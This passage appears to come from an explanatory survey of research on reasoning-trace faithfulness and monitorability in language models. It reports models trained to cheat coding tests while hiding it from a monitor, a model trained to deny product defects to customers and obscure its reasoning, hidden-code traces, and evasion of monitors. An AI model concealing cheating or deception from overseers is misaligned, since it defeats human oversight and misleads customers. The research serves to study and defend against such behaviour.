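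One test in the system card supports this. Astra had to solve a mathematics problem during another task without alerting a monitor. It could solve the problems, but a monitor with access to its reasoning and actions detected the extra mathematics every time. This fits the results from the puzzles and the calculated hints, where models wrote down what they could not work out internally. However, detection was easy because the monitor was instructed to look for irrelevant mathematics.

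Even when a task requires written reasoning, a model may leave out the important part. The loan officer in the previous section wrote out its assessments but never gave nationality as a reason. A stronger model could likewise write down the hard calculations in a plan but omit the plan's purpose, which takes no calculation.

### Reasoning transplanted from another decision

Testing a model without a trace shows what it could do, but researchers still have to test whether it acts on a trace when it writes one. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this in gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI that is much smaller than Astra. The model must collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small maze drawn in text. At each step it sees the whole maze, writes some reasoning and moves left, right, up or down.

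The researchers took the prompt from one decision and attached the beginning of a trace from another decision that had ended in a different move. For example, if the model had gone left in the first case and up in the second, they gave it the first maze with the second trace and made it choose a move immediately. They built 396 such pairs, cutting the trace after about 10%, 50% or 90% of its length.

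At all three cuts, the model favoured the move that matched the transplanted reasoning, giving it an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move that matched the prompt. The strict form of the bypass hypothesis is clearly wrong for this agent.

The maze layout was always the same, so the two prompts differed mainly in the agent's position and whether it had the key. A transplanted trace may have restated the position from the other prompt, and the model may have taken its location from that text. The model would still be depending on the trace, but more on its description of the scene than on its argument.

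The result for the shortest cut is surprisingly strong, given that in ordinary traces the model's eventual move had an average probability of only 0.35 over the first tenth of the text, so the transplanted traces may have come from unusually clear decisions. The conflict between prompt and trace is also artificial, as it was when Trinh and colleagues gave a robot arm the wrong object names.

In a second test, Okcu and colleagues kept the trace and added one sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct. The table covers the 201 cases where the model had eventually made a different move.

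| Probability of the eventual move before the added sentence | Switched to the suggested move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or above | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. The agent thus depends heavily on its text, but an unsupported assertion can redirect it, so this dependence does not guarantee good reasoning.

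The text also mattered when no one interfered with it. When the model was forced to move before writing anything, it gave the move it eventually chose an average probability of 0.34, not far above the 0.25 expected if four moves were equally likely. Over the last quarter of the trace, the average was 0.92. The rise was almost the same when Okcu and colleagues counted only the text before the first mention of a possible move, so the model was not just repeating a move it had already named.

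The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the trace. Where the choice later appeared in words, the preference had nearly always settled first, by a median of 523 tokens. The trace can therefore still read like deliberation long after the choice has stabilised. Scalena and colleagues found a similar pattern in three models of roughly this size.

Okcu and colleagues named the paper after the belief–action gap, which is a different comparison. They trained classifiers to estimate the agent's position, and the state of the key and door, from the network's internal activity. They also inferred from the agent's moves how much it valued each position. The gap is how much value the agent loses by making its actual move instead of the best move for the estimated position.

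Writing a trace reduced this gap from 0.467 to 0.268, even though the share of cases in which the classifiers correctly identified the position fell from 34.8% to 13.1% in situations they had not trained on. Okcu and colleagues infer that reasoning can help the agent act on its information without making that information more precise. This inference is tentative because the model of what the agent valued predicted only 29.2% of its moves before reasoning and 45.2% after. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each condition, so the two gaps are not on quite the same scale.

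The agent also sometimes failed to use information that it could report. In three cases it walked into a wall even though it correctly answered, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. The study examined a single finished model, so it can't show whether SFT or RL made the moves depend on the text.

### Rewarding traces that carry information

Developers could train models to write more informative traces instead of relying on models to need them. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate stage for this after the usual training. The stage doesn't reward correct answers or use labels for good and bad behaviour. It also leaves out feedback from a monitor, because a model trained on a monitor's verdicts can learn to evade the monitor.

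They want to increase the conditional mutual information, introduced earlier, between the trace *Z* and the output *O*, given the prompt *X*:

I(*O*; *Z* | *X*)

To estimate it, the method samples *n* traces and outputs for one prompt, as GRPO does anyway, then calculates how probable each output would have been after each of the traces. The reward for attempt *i* is

*r*ᵢ = (1/length of *o*ᵢ) × [ ln p(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ᵢ) − ln( average over *k* of p(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ₖ) ) ]

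Suppose the first of four attempts gives the one-token answer "yes". If "yes" has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of the other three, the average is 0.3 and the reward is ln(0.9/0.3), or about 1.10. If "yes" has a probability of 0.9 after all four traces, the reward is ln 1 = 0, because the trace made no difference.

If the model always gives the same output to a question, no trace for that question receives any reward. The method therefore provides the least training signal on easy questions, where the model is also most likely to answer without using its trace.

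Raising the average could leave the worst traces unchanged, so Anwar and colleagues cap the reward at the 75th percentile of attempts. An attempt above the cap earns no extra reward for being more informative, so training concentrates on the lower three quarters.

A model could also earn the reward with a private code. It might begin with "Let me think" whenever it was going to answer yes and "Let's think" whenever it was going to answer no. The trace would then predict the output perfectly and tell a reader nothing. To discourage this, the method limits how far p(*o* | *x*, *z*), the probability of an output after a given trace, can move from its value in the original model:

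maximise *R*(*θ*) subject to *D*(new ‖ original) ≤ *ε*

Here *θ* is the model's weights, *R* is the capped reward across attempts, and *D* is the χ² divergence, which serves the same purpose as the KL penalty described earlier. The information reward adjusts only trace tokens, and the limit adjusts only output tokens. This mainly changes which traces the model writes, while keeping what each trace leads to roughly the same. Like outcome reward, the method builds on links between text and output that the model already has.

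Three of the experiments used models with damaged traces. In one, the researchers had trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write programs that passed visible tests while hiding its cheating from a monitor. They used hidden tests to check which programs actually worked.

| Stage | Cheated | Passed the hidden tests | Cheating the monitor caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
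| Information reward, no limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Information reward with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the limit, cheating that escaped the monitor fell from about 85% of attempts to about 17%. Most of the drop came from the model cheating less, since the monitor still missed more than half of the remaining cheating. Without the limit, the model cheated least, but the monitor wrongly flagged a fifth of the other programs, and far fewer programs worked.

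Anwar and colleagues also paired traces from the old and new models with code written by the other model. Most of the improvement came from the new model's traces, from which the old model would also have written correct code. Changing which model wrote the code from a given trace made little difference. So even in a model trained to conceal cheating, the program depended on the trace. This is better evidence of dependence than the monitor's success rate.

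In another experiment, gpt-oss-120b had learned from invented documents to hide product defects from customers and to make its reasoning about this harder to read. The new training reduced the share of responses that denied a real defect from 55.6% to 24.5%. The monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials, up from 39.5%.

The third kind of damage came from training the same model to write shorter traces, which developers do to save computation. A judge model rated the traces from 0 to 4 for completeness and readability. On graduate-level science questions, the combined score had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training recovered 56% of this loss and kept 80% of the saving in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss. The original loss was small, so the recovery on the science questions was less than 0.2 points.

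The method also helped when nobody had deliberately damaged the traces. Anwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on three sets of harmful requests, and had monitors predict from part of a trace whether the response would be safe. A monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe responses) rose from 63.8% to 74.6% on one set and by about 5 points on each of the other two. In a post about the work, Bakker and Anwar (2026) report that traces and outputs also became more consistent with each other across the different settings. As with the driving models, the more consistent traces may not have had more influence on the output.

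Anwar and colleagues tested influence more directly by stopping traces at successive points and checking whether each added stretch changed the probability of the model's final answer. They counted a stretch if they were at least 95% confident that it had changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. Before the new training, only 41.9% of gpt-oss-120b's traces on the science questions contained at least one such stretch. This suggests that a fairly large model often answers difficult questions without any one passage making much difference, though the other traces could still be useful if many small changes add up.

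After the new training, 45.5% of traces contained an influential stretch, a change well within the margin of error. The average trace had also grown from 71 sentences to 115, which gave it more chances to contain such a stretch, and influential stretches made up a slightly smaller share of the text. In the model trained to write short traces, the share of traces with an influential stretch rose from 37.4% to 41.9%, and the share of stretches that were influential rose from 26.4% to 30.7%, but these margins of error overlap too. The training clearly made outputs easier to predict from the traces, but the evidence that it made answers depend more on the traces is much weaker.
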